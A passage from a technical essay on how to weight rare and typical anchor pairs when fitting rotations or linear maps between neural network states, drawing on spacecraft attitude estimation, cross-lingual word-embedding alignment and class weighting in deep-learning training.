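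Unlike star directions, states from two networks usually need a shift as well as a rotation, so the map becomes $Qx + t$. For any $Q$, the best shift is $t = \bar y - Q\bar x$, where $\bar x = \sum_i w_i x_i / \sum_i w_i$ is the weighted mean of the source states and $\bar y$ is that of the target states. The engineer subtracts these means, fits $Q$ to the centred states, and then computes $t$. The means must use the same weights as the rotation, because combining plain means with a weighted rotation generally gives a map that is best under neither equal nor importance weights. In a set with equal numbers of typical and rare anchors, the plain mean lies midway between the two groups' centres, while the importance-weighted mean lies 1% of the way from the typical centre to the rare one.

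The same method works in any number of dimensions. Maystre and colleagues apply it to embedding models, with equal weights and without the fourth step, because a reflection is as good as a rotation for aligning embeddings. They retrained a film recommender on successive months of ratings and aligned each new version with an old one. Orthogonal maps were better for finding similar films across versions than general linear maps or three methods that changed the training itself. For predicting a film's genre, orthogonal maps again did better than general linear maps, but the three training methods did better than both.

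Network states often have lengths other than one, unlike star directions. An anchor whose states are twice as long in both systems adds four times as much to $B$, so long states get extra influence beyond their assigned weights. Scaling every state to length one removes this extra influence, if the engineer can discard the lengths.

### Two groups that need different rotations

Suppose the states lie in a plane and all have length one. The right rotation is 0° for typical anchors and 30° for rare ones. A rotation that misses the right angle by $\delta$ leaves a squared error of $2(1-\cos\delta)$. With a rare weight share of $\alpha$, the fit therefore minimizes

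$$2(1-\alpha)(1-\cos\theta) + 2\alpha\,(1-\cos(30^\circ-\theta)),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\tan\theta = \frac{\alpha \sin 30^\circ}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos 30^\circ}.$$

Putting half the weight on rare anchors gives a rotation of 15° and a squared error of 0.068 in both groups. With 1% of the weight on them, the rotation is about 0.29° and the squared error in the rare group is 0.263, compared with 0.268 for a map fitted without rare anchors. When the rare anchors' share of the weight, $\alpha$, is small, the angle is close to $30\alpha$ degrees, so the trade-off is nearly the same as in the constructed set.

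In a plane, the fit has to compromise between the two groups because it has only one angle. With more dimensions, it may not have to. If the rare states lie in directions perpendicular to all the typical ones in both systems, one orthogonal map can rotate each group by its own angle, and the weights hardly matter. The fit has to compromise only where the groups share directions. Comparing the weighted and unweighted fits on held-out anchors shows how much the groups conflict.

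### Weights for noise and weights for frequency

The weights in the constructed set corrected for how often each kind of state occurs. Spacecraft engineers instead weight observations because some instruments are noisier than others. In one test from Markley and Mortari's *New Developments in Quaternion Estimation from Vector Observations*, a telescope measures one direction to within an arcsecond, while two coarse sensors, such as a sun sensor and a magnetometer, are off by about a degree.

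Markley, in *Attitude Determination Using Vector Observations*, explains how to choose the weights in such a case. Assume that each error is perpendicular to the true direction and follows a Gaussian distribution with variance $\sigma_i^2$ along each axis. The negative logarithm of the probability of the observations is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\lVert y_i - Qx_i\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

plus terms that do not depend on $Q$. Setting $w_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$ therefore turns Wahba's problem into maximum likelihood. The telescope's observation gets about 13 million times the weight of a coarse one.

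Weights as unequal as these can make some algorithms inaccurate. QUEST, the most widely used, first flew on the MAGSAT mission in 1979 and avoids the singular value decomposition to save time. In a thousand simulated trials with the telescope and two coarse sensors, Markley and Mortari found a typical roll error about the telescope's axis of 9.5° with the singular value decomposition and 48° with QUEST after one round of refinement. Importance weights of 0.02 and 1.98 differ far too little to cause this problem, and the singular value decomposition avoids it in any case.

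If one map is right for all states, inverse-variance weights give the most precise estimate of it. Otherwise, they favour whichever group happens to be less noisy.

Suppose there are 500 typical and 500 rare anchors in the plane, and the rare ones have a tenth of the noise standard deviation. Inverse-variance weights then count each rare anchor 100 times as heavily as a typical one. The fitted rotation is 29.7°, which is almost exactly right for the rare inputs that make up 1% of use but wrong by nearly 30° for the other 99%.

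An engineer can also multiply the two weights. Each term of the objective is then a negative log-likelihood times a correction for frequency, so the fit chooses the rotation that minimizes an estimate of the average negative log-likelihood over inputs in use. In the example, the total weights become 0.99 for typical anchors and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for rare ones, and the rotation is about 15°.

That is far from the 0.29° that importance weights alone give. The product measures each error in units of its noise, so a 1° error on a rare state counts as much as a 10° error on a typical one. In the constructed set, this corresponds to treating a rare error as $c = 100$ times as harmful. This makes sense if whatever uses the translated state needs more precision where the noise is lower. If the goal is the smallest average squared error in use, it is better to leave out the inverse variances when the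 sample is large and no single map fits both groups.

Noise is also harder to estimate for translation maps. A star tracker gives slightly different readings each time, but a network usually computes the same state from the same input. The noise is instead whatever part of the target state the source state does not predict, and the engineer has to estimate it from the errors of a fitted map, which also include misfit. In the plane, the importance-weighted rotation leaves a squared error of 0.263 on rare anchors even without noise. An engineer who mistook this error for noise would give the rare anchors even less weight, which would make their errors slightly larger. The engineer can avoid this by fitting a separate map to each group and measuring the noise around that group's own map.

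### How precisely the observations fix the rotation

A small error in the fitted attitude is itself a small rotation, which three angles describe, one about each axis. With inverse-variance weights, the covariance of these angles is approximately

$$P = \left[\sum_i \frac{I - y_i y_i^\top}{\sigma_i^2}\right]^{-1},$$

a formula that Markley and Mortari credit to Malcolm Shuster. The matrix in brackets adds up the information from the observations. Subtracting $y_i y_i^\top$ from the identity removes the part that lies along the observed direction, because turning the spacecraft about the line to a star does not move that star. If an observation makes an angle $\psi_i$ with some axis, it contributes $\sin^2\psi_i/\sigma_i^2$ to the information about rotation around that axis.

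Markley and Mortari apply the formula to a tracker that follows five stars with noise of 6 arcseconds. One star is in the centre of the view and the other four are about 4.3° from it. The predicted error is 3.8 arcseconds in where the tracker points, but 40 arcseconds in its roll about the line of sight. Their thousand simulated trials gave 3.8 and 38 arcseconds.

Better weights cannot reduce the roll error, because the formula already assumes the weights that give the most precise estimate. The error is large because all five stars lie close to the line of sight. The central star provides no information about roll, and each of the others provides only $\sin^2 4.3^\circ$, or about 0.6%, of what a star at right angles to the line of sight would. Adding one star at right angles, with the same noise, would reduce the roll error from 40 arcseconds to about 6.

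The roll error is also hard to see in the residuals. A roll of 40 arcseconds moves the outer stars by only 3 arcseconds, half the measurement noise, but it moves a star at right angles to the roll axis by the full 40. So a good fit at bunched anchors does not guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

Rare anchors are often bunched in this way, since they tend to resemble one another. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 independent angles, one for each pair of axes. An anchor lying along one axis constrains only the 767 angles that involve that axis. Five hundred rare anchors in nearly the same direction determine those 767 angles very well but constrain the others little. The map will then carry the centre of the rare cluster to the right place, but it may still confuse the differences between rare states, and those differences might distinguish a real emergency from a harmless look-alike.

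The full covariance for 768 dimensions would have about 87 billion entries, but the engineer does not need to compute it, because Markley and Mortari give an equivalent form that uses the singular values of $B$. With inverse-variance weights and the same noise in every direction, the variance of the angle between singular directions $j$ and $k$ is $1/(s_j + s_k)$. For small errors, this holds in any number of dimensions. If both singular values are tiny, the anchors barely determine the angle. With fewer than 767 anchors, at least two singular values are zero, and the decomposition fills in the missing part of the rotation arbitrarily.

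These formulas hold only for inverse-variance weights. For any other weights, including importance weights, write $H = \sum_i w_i (I - y_i y_i^\top)$. The covariance in three dimensions is then

$$H^{-1}\left[\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2\,(I - y_i y_i^\top)\right]H^{-1}.$$

This covariance describes only the scatter caused by noise. If typical and rare states need different rotations, adding more anchors will shrink the covariance around a compromise rotation that is wrong for both.

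### Choosing weights when the noise is unknown

All of this assumes that the engineer knows the variances. These can be hard to determine in flight, and engineers may fall back on rough judgements of how good a measurement is. In *Measurement weighting strategies for satellite attitude estimation*, Enright and Dzamba (2014) found that the most direct substitute for the true variances is the noise-equivalent angle, which expresses the noise in a star's measured position as an error in its direction. Simple laboratory measurements can show how this noise varies with the star's brightness and its place in the field of view, and a curve fitted to these measurements supplies a weight for any star. Enright and Dzamba also compared calibrations from several instruments to see how much accuracy engineers would lose by using a simpler relation instead of calibrating each unit.

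The gain over equal weights can be modest. *An enhanced Cramér-Rao bound weighted method for attitude accuracy improvement* (2016) gives more weight to stars that are bright, slow-moving or near the centre of the view. In simulations and ground tests, this weighting reduced attitude uncertainty by 10–20%, with the clearest benefit in parts of the sky where stars are unevenly spread.

Assuming the wrong variances can increase the pointing error and also make the software underestimate it. Markley and Mortari simulated a problem first seen in data from the Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite. One observation had noise of 1° and two had noise of 0.1°, but the software assumed 0.1° for all three and weighted them equally. The typical pointing error was 0.49°, whereas the covariance formula gives about 0.10° for the correct weights. With the wrong variances, the same formula gives 0.08°, so the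 software would have reported about a sixth of the actual error. The roll error rose only from 0.93° to 0.96°, because the noisy observation lay along the roll axis and had no influence on roll.

The residuals did show a problem. With correct variances and three observations, the weighted sum of squared errors should stay below about 8 in 95% of trials, but in this test it exceeded 100 in almost half of them. The same check is possible for a translation map, but there a large sum could also mean that the map is misspecified.

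Weights that account for only part of the noise can be worse than equal weights. *Hessian-matching Based Weighting for Attitude Determination Using Short-Range DoA Measurements* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle that finds its attitude from four radio beacons. The vehicle measures the direction of each beacon and compares it with the direction computed from the vehicle's and beacon's positions. Both directions contain errors, and a position error changes the computed direction more when the beacon is close. A beacon 3 metres away had the most precise measured direction but the least precise computed one. Weights based only on errors in the measured directions gave this beacon 41% of the total weight. Weights based on both errors gave it 5%, close to the 4% that a numerical search found to be best.

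The full weights reduced the error at the 90th percentile by 31% compared with equal weights, and by 46% compared with the incomplete weights. The incomplete weights were therefore about 27% worse than equal weights. Translation maps have the same two-sided problem, because either system may represent an unusual input poorly. An engineer could easily make the same mistake by judging an anchor's quality from the source system alone.

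A single weight per anchor also assumes that the noise is equal in all directions perpendicular to the observed one. Cheng, Crassidis and Markley show that this can be a poor approximation for cameras with a wide field of view, especially near the edge. Tu and colleagues replaced the single weights with full noise covariances and reduced the error by 4% in one setting and by 12% in another, where the noise was much more uneven. But the simple four-step solution no longer applied, so they had to solve the problem iteratively, and the result was sensitive to a tuning constant. With 768 dimensions, a full noise covariance has 295,296 separate entries, far more than an engineer could estimate reliably from 500 rare anchors.

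Uneven noise also lets engineers choose weights that favour the angle they care about most. Tu and colleagues added an accurate accelerometer, which senses gravity and so determines two of the three angles, but not the heading. They weighted the beacons for heading alone, which reduced the heading error by a further 22.5% compared with weights chosen for overall accuracy. With a cheaper accelerometer, the overall weights worked better because the beacons were still needed for the other two angles.

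Another approach estimates quality from the observations themselves. Kim (2024), in *Detection of Degraded Star Observation Using Singular Values for Improved Attitude Determination*, uses the fact that rotating a set of directions leaves its singular values unchanged. If the singular values of the observed stars differ from those of the catalogued ones, at least one observation is probably bad, and the method reduces its weight. This improved accuracy in simulations. The method would be risky for a translation map fitted to typical and rare anchors together. If the rare states follow a different rotation from the typical ones, they will also fail this test, even if both systems represent them cleanly. The method would then reduce the weight of the anchors that the engineer made a special effort to collect.

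## Word translation: maps that serve common words better than rare ones

Between about 2013 and 2020, researchers tried to translate words by mapping one language's word vectors onto another's. This was the first large test of how translation maps handle rare items. Language models that translate whole sentences directly have since replaced the method, but engineers with rare anchors face the same problem it had with rare words.

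A word embedding is a vector, typically of 300 numbers, that a small network learns for a word from the words around it in a large collection of text. Researchers trained the embeddings for each language separately and took their anchors from a seed dictionary, a list of pairs of words with the same meaning in the two languages. The earliest work, in 2013, used the 5,000 most frequent words of the source language. Researchers fitted a linear or orthogonal map to the pairs, applied it to the vector of a new word, and took the nearest vector in the target language as the translation. Accuracy is the share of held-out words translated correctly.

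Linear maps worked well for common European languages. Yang, Luo and colleagues compared methods for translating words between English and each of French, German, Spanish and Italian in *Learning Unsupervised Word Mapping by Maximizing Mean Discrepancy* (2018). An early general linear map and an early orthogonal map both averaged 74% over the eight directions.

### Common words and rare words

Yang and colleagues then split the test words into common words, the 20,000 most frequent, and rare words, the rest. Their own method did far worse on the rare words, and they report the same weakness in every method they tried.

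Ri and Tsuruoka (2020), in *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings*, mapped French, German, Russian and Japanese vectors to English ones. For each language they compared the 500 most frequent test words with the 500 rarest, and the frequent words scored clearly higher. They had drawn 5,000 anchors and 2,000 test words at random from the same dictionary, so rare words were about as common among the anchors as in the test. A shortage of rare anchors therefore can't be the whole explanation. (Google Translate had supplied the dictionary, and some of its rare pairs may have been wrong.)

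Poor accuracy on rare words was a serious failing, because people could already look up the common ones. *Don't Forget the Long Tail!* (2019) argues that translating rare and new words is the main purpose of the task. In the constructed example, this corresponds to a high $c$, which measures how much a rare error matters relative to a common one. The same study found that less frequent words generally translate worse, but also that some grammatical forms translate badly even when the word is among the most frequent.

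*Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Unsupervised Bitext Construction and Word Alignment* (2021) collects pairs of sentences that are probably translations of each other and identifies which words in them correspond. This method beat vector rotation overall, and by a larger margin on low-frequency words, where rotation was weakest.

### A seed dictionary of less frequent words

Shakurova, Nyari and colleagues (2019), in *Best Practices for Learning Domain-Specific Cross-Lingual Embeddings*, tested the effect of rarer anchors on software that finds job titles and employers in CVs. They trained the software on English CVs, mapped German or Dutch word vectors into the English space, and ran the software on German or Dutch CVs. One seed dictionary held the 5,000 most frequent words in the CVs, and another held 5,000 words between the top 5% and the top 10% by frequency. The table gives F1 scores,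 first for software trained only on English CVs and then for software also trained on 200 CVs in the other language.

| Seed dictionary | German, English training only | German, with 200 CVs | Dutch, English training only | Dutch, with 200 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 most frequent | 75.8 | 81.1 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| 5,000 less frequent | 70.2 | 81.0 | 71.6 | 80.9 |
| 1,000 most frequent | 72.2 | 80.1 | 77.8 | 79.3 |

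When the software was trained only on English, a map fitted to 1,000 common anchors did better than one fitted to 5,000 less common ones. Shakurova and colleagues traced much of the drop in performance to a few very common words missing from the dictionary, such as *Erfahrung* ("experience") and the words used in section headings. These words appear in the same contexts as job titles and employers, so the software mistook them for the items it was meant to extract. Training on a couple of hundred German CVs was enough for it to learn the difference.

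This is only weak evidence against oversampling. The second dictionary replaced the common words instead of adding rarer ones to them, and the score covers whole CVs, where common words matter most. The experiment therefore measured the typical error after a large shift of weight away from typical anchors, and the constructed example also implies that this error should rise. Shakurova and colleagues tested word translation directly on a general dictionary of 1,500 pairs, but accuracy never exceeded 2.8% with any dictionary. For German it fell from 1.7% to 1.0%, about 25 correct words to 15. Neither test shows whether the rarer anchors improved the translation of rare words.

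### Noisy vectors or a map that varies

One explanation for the poor results on rare words is that their vectors are noisy, since a word that occurs twenty times gets its vector from only twenty contexts. Yang and colleagues point to the lower quality of these vectors, and Ri and Tsuruoka have some evidence consistent with this. They varied how many neighbouring words count as context. When one language's text came from Wikipedia and the other's from news, wider contexts helped frequent words but hurt rare ones, especially in French and Russian. They conjecture that rare words, unlike frequent ones, have too few contexts to average out irrelevant neighbours.

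The other explanation is that the map is misspecified, because words in different parts of the space need different matrices. Nakashole and Flauger (2018) tested this in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*. They picked seven words, including *multivitamins*, and defined each one's neighbourhood as all words whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it. They then fitted a linear map from English to German for each neighbourhood, plus one shared map for all of them. Each neighbourhood had 500 test words, and a translation counted as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest.

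| Neighbourhood | Training pairs | Shared map | Map from *multivitamins* | Own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 3,415 | 58.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| antibiotic | 3,507 | 61.1% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| disease | 2,478 | 69.3% | 59.2% | 73.4% |
| blowflies | 2,434 | 71.4% | 28.4% | 73.2% |
| dinosaur | 990 | 63.2% | 14.7% | 77.1% |
| orchids | 2,981 | 73.7% | 19.3% | 78.0% |
| copenhagen | 2,083 | 38.5% | 31.2% | 67.4% |

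Nakashole and Flauger found that the map fitted to words near *multivitamins* is less accurate for words farther away, and that its matrix is less similar to the matrices of distant neighbourhoods. They take this as evidence that the true map is not linear. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because words near *multivitamins* are bunched together and provide little information about directions they don't span. A map fitted to them could fail on *dinosaurs* even if one matrix were right for the whole language.

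The comparison between the shared map and each neighbourhood's own map is more convincing. The shared map was trained on all of the neighbourhood's pairs and thousands of others, yet near *copenhagen* it was 29 points worse. If one matrix were right everywhere, the extra pairs should have helped or at least done no harm. Part of the gap may come from the training method, which pushes each translated word closer to its true partner than to a randomly chosen wrong one. In a local fit the wrong partners presumably come from the same neighbourhood, so the local map is trained on finer distinctions.

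Nakashole and Flauger repeated the experiment with seven neighbourhoods each for Portuguese and Swedish. Across all 21 neighbourhoods, the four largest gains from a local map were 24 to 33 points, around the proper names *copenhagen*, *giovannini*, *gerardo* and *kristoffersen*. In the other 17, the local map ranged from 2 points worse to 14 points better. One linear map was therefore nearly good enough for much of the vocabulary but did badly on names.

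These neighbourhoods are topics, though, and a topic can contain both common and rare words. The shared map did well near some of the most obscure words in the experiment. In Swedish it scored 81% near *laticeps* and 85% near *femoralis*, which are parts of Latin species names, but only 58% near *species*. The Latin names probably helped because they look the same in both languages, and these embeddings (fastText) use a word's letter sequences as well as its contexts.

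Both explanations have some support, and they call for different remedies. If rare words' vectors are merely noisy, a separate map for them will hardly help, and giving noisy anchors less weight will make a shared map more precise. If rare words follow a different map, giving them less weight will increase their errors. An engineer can test which is the case by fitting a map to the rare anchors alone and comparing its error on held-out rare anchors with the shared map's. A much lower error suggests that rare words follow a different map. If the error barely changes, noise is the more likely cause, provided there were enough rare anchors to fit a map.

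### Weights based on translation frequency

Ni, Dinu and Florian (2017), in *Weakly Supervised Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition via Effective Annotation and Representation Projection*, put explicit weights on the word pairs. They wanted to run an English system for finding names of people, places and organizations on text in other languages. Their seed pairs came from translated text in which software had matched individual words. With $v_i$ for the vector of the foreign word and $u_i$ for that of the English word, they chose the matrix $M$ that minimizes

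$$\sum_i w_i \lVert u_i - M v_i \rVert^2 , \qquad w_i = \hat P(\text{English word}_i \mid \text{foreign word}_i).$$

The weight is the fraction of the foreign word's occurrences that the software matched to this English word. Ni and colleagues describe it as giving more frequent pairs more importance, but it favours unambiguous words regardless of how common they are. For example, a word that occurs 20 times and always has the same translation gets a weight of 1, while a word that occurs 10,000 times and splits evenly between four translations gets a weight of 0.25 for each pair.

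Ni and colleagues dropped pairs below a minimum frequency, which left 5,000 to 6,000 per language, because larger dictionaries seemed to make the results worse. This cutoff also removes pairs whose weight is unreliable, since a word that occurs once always gets a weight of 1. The weights of the remaining pairs are unrelated to how rare the words are. The scores they report for Japanese, Korean, German and Portuguese are for the whole name-finding system with the weighted map, so they don't show how much the weights contributed.

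True importance weights for running text would multiply Ni and colleagues' $w_i$ by the frequency of the foreign word. A seed dictionary lists each pair once, however often it occurs, so it already oversamples rare words heavily. To undo this, the weight must be proportional to the frequency of the pair, which is the product of those two factors.

The extra factor would be ruinous. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the word of rank $r$ occurs about $1/r$ times as often as the most common word. With 5,000 words and one translation each, weights of $1/r$ give an effective sample size of

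$$\frac{\left(\sum_{r=1}^{5000} 1/r\right)^2}{\sum_{r=1}^{5000} 1/r^2} \approx \frac{9.09^2}{1.64} \approx 50 .$$

A linear map between 300-dimensional spaces has 90,000 coefficients, and with full importance weights the fit would depend mostly on a few dozen words such as "the" and "of". Full weights effectively removed only half the anchors in the two-group example because the typical anchors all had the same weight. When frequencies vary continuously over several orders of magnitude, full weights are hardly usable, and the partial weights described earlier are much more attractive. Taking square roots of the Zipf weights raises the effective sample size to about 2,200.

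Researchers can also weight words unintentionally. They often scale every vector to length one before fitting a map, but Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, found that rotations fitted to unscaled vectors worked better. They attribute this to longer vectors tending to be less noisy and based on more text. Leaving vectors unscaled therefore gives more weight to words with less noisy vectors. If an engineer has oversampled rare inputs, leaving the vectors unscaled could reduce those inputs' influence on the map.

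### Weights based on misfit

Sachidananda, Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Filtered Inner Product Projection for Crosslingual Embedding Alignment*, judge each pair by how well it fits with the others. If a word and its translation really correspond, the word should be about as similar to each of the other seed words as its translation is to theirs. For pair $i$, the misfit is

$$m_i = \sum_j \left(\tilde x_i^\top x_j - y_i^\top y_j\right)^2 ,$$

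where $\tilde x_i$ is the source vector after an earlier step that has adjusted it slightly towards the target language. The method then fits a rotation by weighted Procrustes, multiplying each pair's error by $1/m_i$.

The idea comes from inverse-variance weighting, with the misfit used in place of the noise variance. However, the formula multiplies the error by $1/m_i$ before squaring it, so the squared error gets a weight of $1/m_i^2$. A pair with twice the misfit of another therefore gets a quarter of the weight, rather than the half that inverse-variance weighting would give it.

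Sachidananda and colleagues compared this with an unweighted rotation on 28 language pairs. They measured mean average precision, which equals the mean reciprocal rank when each word has one correct translation. The weights raised the score from 0.336 to 0.344 with 1,000 seed pairs and from 0.440 to 0.442 with 5,000. The improvement was small but appeared in 27 of the 28 language pairs with the smaller dictionary and 21 with the larger. The larger gain with the smaller dictionary is consistent with the weights mainly reducing noise, which matters more when there are fewer anchors. The scores are averages over all test words, so they could hide a loss on rare ones.

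A simple example produces such a loss. Of 1,000 anchors, 100 are rare. Typical states follow one rotation and rare states another, with no noise and no adjustment step. Two anchors from the same group then have the same similarity in both systems, but a typical anchor and a rare one generally do not. Each rare anchor therefore has mismatched similarities with 900 others, and each typical anchor with only 100. On average, a rare anchor's misfit is nine times that of a typical anchor, and its weight is 1/81 as large.

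The rare weight share, $\alpha$, falls from 10% to 0.14%. If rare states make up 1% of use, full importance weights would give them a 1% share, about seven times as much. Yet every rare anchor in this example is perfectly accurate, and the rare anchors carry the only information about the second rotation. With 500 anchors in each group, the misfits would be equal and the weights would change nothing. Without noise, then, the misfit shows only which group is in the minority.

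A large misfit can also mean that the pair is wrong, and then the method is right to nearly ignore it. An early step in the method discards comparisons between words whose similarity differs too much between the languages. For English and Italian, it discarded the fewest comparisons for pairs like *china* and *cina*, or *piano* and *pianoforte*, and the most for pairs like *case* and *astuccio*. An *astuccio* is a small case for spectacles or pencils, while English texts mostly use "case" in other senses, so the two vectors describe different things. Fitting a map to this pair would pull the map towards a false correspondence, even if the engineer cares about rare words.

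An engineer can separate wrong pairs from unusual ones by computing each rare anchor's misfit against other rare anchors only. In the constructed case, this misfit drops to zero for every correct pair, while a wrongly matched pair still stands out. The method requires enough rare anchors for the correct ones to form a clear majority. With ten, checking each pair by hand is better.

Automatic checks can also reject good anchors. Some researchers translate each word into the other language and back, and drop the pair if the result differs from the original word. Shakurova and colleagues decided against this check because it would have removed words that were crucial for their task. For example, the German *persönliche* translates to "personal", which translates back to *persönlich*, so the pair fails even though the translation is correct.

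### Separate maps instead of weights

If typical and rare states need different matrices, a separate map for each removes the conflict, as two slopes did in the constructed example. Nakashole and Flauger's local maps show that this can work with real data, though it requires more anchors.

The smallest English–German neighbourhood in the study, around *dinosaur*, had 990 training pairs, or 3.3 anchors per dimension, and its own map scored 14 points higher than the shared one. At 768 dimensions, the same ratio would require about 2,500 anchors per region, or 50,000 for twenty regions. An engineer with 500 rare anchors has too few to determine a separate 768-dimensional map, whether linear or orthogonal.

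Local maps also need a rule for choosing between them, because the wrong map can be much less accurate than the shared one. The *multivitamins* map translated only 14.7% of the words near *dinosaur* correctly, against 63.2% for the shared map and 77.1% for the local *dinosaur* map. If every wrong choice were that bad, local maps would still beat the shared map as long as the rule sent fewer than about 22% of these words to the wrong map. For words, the rule can use cosine similarity to the centre of each neighbourhood, which needs no extra data.

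Nakashole (2018) proposes NORMA as a less demanding alternative to separate maps, arguing that those require someone to find good neighbourhoods and then collect enough training pairs in each. NORMA learns 2,000 neighbourhood centres along with a single map, so all neighbourhoods share the same training pairs. It multiplies a word's vector by each centre, appends the 2,000 results to the vector, compresses the result back to the original size and applies a matrix. The best version for distant languages translated 50.3% of words correctly from English to Russian and 43.3% from English to Chinese, about two percentage points above the best earlier methods in the comparison. On French, German and Spanish it was two to three points behind. Nakashole also reports a large gain on rare words between related languages.

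But every step in this version is linear, so the whole chain is equivalent to one matrix and treats all regions alike. Its advantage on Russian and Chinese must therefore come from how it learns that matrix. Another version adds a nonlinear layer and can in principle vary between regions, but it scored only 33.1% on Chinese. So the support for region-specific maps comes from the separately fitted ones, each fitted on about a thousand pairs or more. A rare group with fewer anchors will usually have to share a map with the typical states, and the engineer still has to choose the group's weight.

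## Class weights in neural networks: how regularization decides what weights do

The effect of weighting the rare anchors depends on the fitting method. With some methods the weight does not change the final map, and with others it changes the map far more than the engineer intended. The clearest experiments on this come from neural classifiers, which engineers often train with class weights. These multiply each example's loss by a number that depends on its class.

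### Weights that fade during training

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each. They trained nine networks from different random starts at each of 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), that number had no clear relation to the weights.

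The networks also largely agreed about individual images, even when their class weights were very different. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of the nine networks at each of the 17 settings, and on average 82% of the votes agreed on an image. Networks that shared a setting and differed only in their random start agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because voting removes some randomness.

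Byrd and Lipton then varied the training to see what preserved the effect. An L2 penalty is a ridge penalty on the network's coefficients, and dropout sets a random half of the hidden values to zero at each training step.

| Training | Did the weights affect the final classifier? |
|---|---|
| Standard, 1,000 epochs | No |
| Stopped early | Yes |
| L2 penalty of 0.001 | Partly |
| Dropout | No |
| 5% of training labels flipped | Hardly |

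Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network during training, also preserved some of the effect, for reasons they could not pin down.

They found the same fading in BERT, a language model that they trained further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Engineers usually stop such training after three or four epochs, but with extreme weights the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. So weights often have an effect in practice, but its size depends on when training stops. Byrd and Lipton object that engineers then have to control this effect through the stopping time or the L2 penalty, and they ask whether there is a principled way to do so.

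They also tested unequal classes by removing some of the cats or dogs from the training set. This made the networks favour the larger class, and class weights did not correct it.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment with weights from 128:1 to 1:128 and three random starts. The weights' effect was gone by about epoch 230. An L2 penalty again restored part of it when the classes were equal in size, and dropout again did not. When the classes were unequal, weights made no difference even with the penalty. Vo suspects that the varying size of the training sets may be the cause and calls for more experiments.

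On a toy dataset with two crescent-shaped classes in a 10:1 ratio, weights did correct a small network's preference for the larger class. Vo trained the toy networks with a very low learning rate, so the effect may not have had time to fade. Vo also tested a shift in the inputs by changing the mix of cats and dogs within a broader class of animals. Every network scored about 50% on a two-way choice, no better than guessing, so the test is uninformative about weights.

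### Why the weights stop mattering

Weights determine which errors a fit reduces at the expense of others. A model that can fit every training example exactly doesn't have to make this tradeoff. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) credits Wen, Yu and Greiner with an early form of this point, which is that if the lowest possible loss is zero, a model that reaches it also minimizes every reweighted version of the loss.

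Classifiers need a longer explanation, because their usual loss never quite reaches zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, provide one. Let $m$ be an example's margin, which is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)} .$$

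A weight of 256 therefore acts like a reduction of 5.5 in the margin. Once the classifier gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its coefficients, so the margins keep growing and a difference of 5.5 matters less and less. In the end, a linear classifier's boundary is the one that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class, whatever the examples' weights.

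Xu and colleagues prove that weights change how fast a linear classifier approaches this boundary but not the boundary itself. Their bound on the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. This slow rate is consistent with the hundreds of epochs in the experiments. Early stopping or a strong L2 penalty keeps the coefficients from growing without limit, but dropout does not, which matches Byrd and Lipton's results.

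If no linear boundary separates the classes, some errors remain and the weights still affect the final boundary. Vo's crescents, with equal numbers in the two classes, show both cases. A linear classifier could not separate them, and its final boundary depended on the weights, whereas a small network could separate them and its final boundary did not depend on the weights.

### Which translation maps this concerns

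Translation maps usually minimize squared error, so the argument about growing margins does not apply to them. The weights can still lose their effect, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.)

Gradient descent fits a linear map by repeatedly adjusting its coefficients a little in the direction that lowers the error. Each adjustment is a combination of the anchors' source states. The anchor weights change the proportions, but the map can move only within the space those states span. If there are fewer anchors than dimensions and the states are linearly independent, exactly one map that gradient descent can reach fits every anchor, so the fit ends there whatever the weights are.

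Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model of 784 coefficients and six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, importance weights and weights that adapted during training all led to the same coefficients. They also proved a similar result for very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The networks used as translators are narrower, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but any network that fits all its anchors exactly also has no errors for the weights to trade off.

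When states have 768 numbers, a linear map can usually fit 500 anchors exactly, whatever their weights. With 1,000 anchors, usually no linear map fits them all, so the weights affect the result. An orthogonal map remains sensitive to weights even when anchors are few. It preserves all lengths and angles, so it can fit every anchor exactly only if the anchors have the same lengths and angles in both systems, which in practice they never quite do.

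Class weights also change the order in which a neural translator learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten. Without class weights, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the rare digits from each other only at step 183. With class weights that favoured the rare digits, it distinguished all four by about step 70.

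They explain this with a simplified two-layer model trained on squared error. When each common class has ten times as many examples as each rare one, the model learns to tell the common classes apart about $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.2, times as fast as the rare ones. Weights proportional to one over the square root of class size make the speeds roughly equal, and the model reaches the same end state with or without them. Importance weights on an oversampled anchor set have the opposite effect and delay learning about rare states. If training stops early, the translator may have learned little about those states.

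### How a ridge penalty magnifies importance weights

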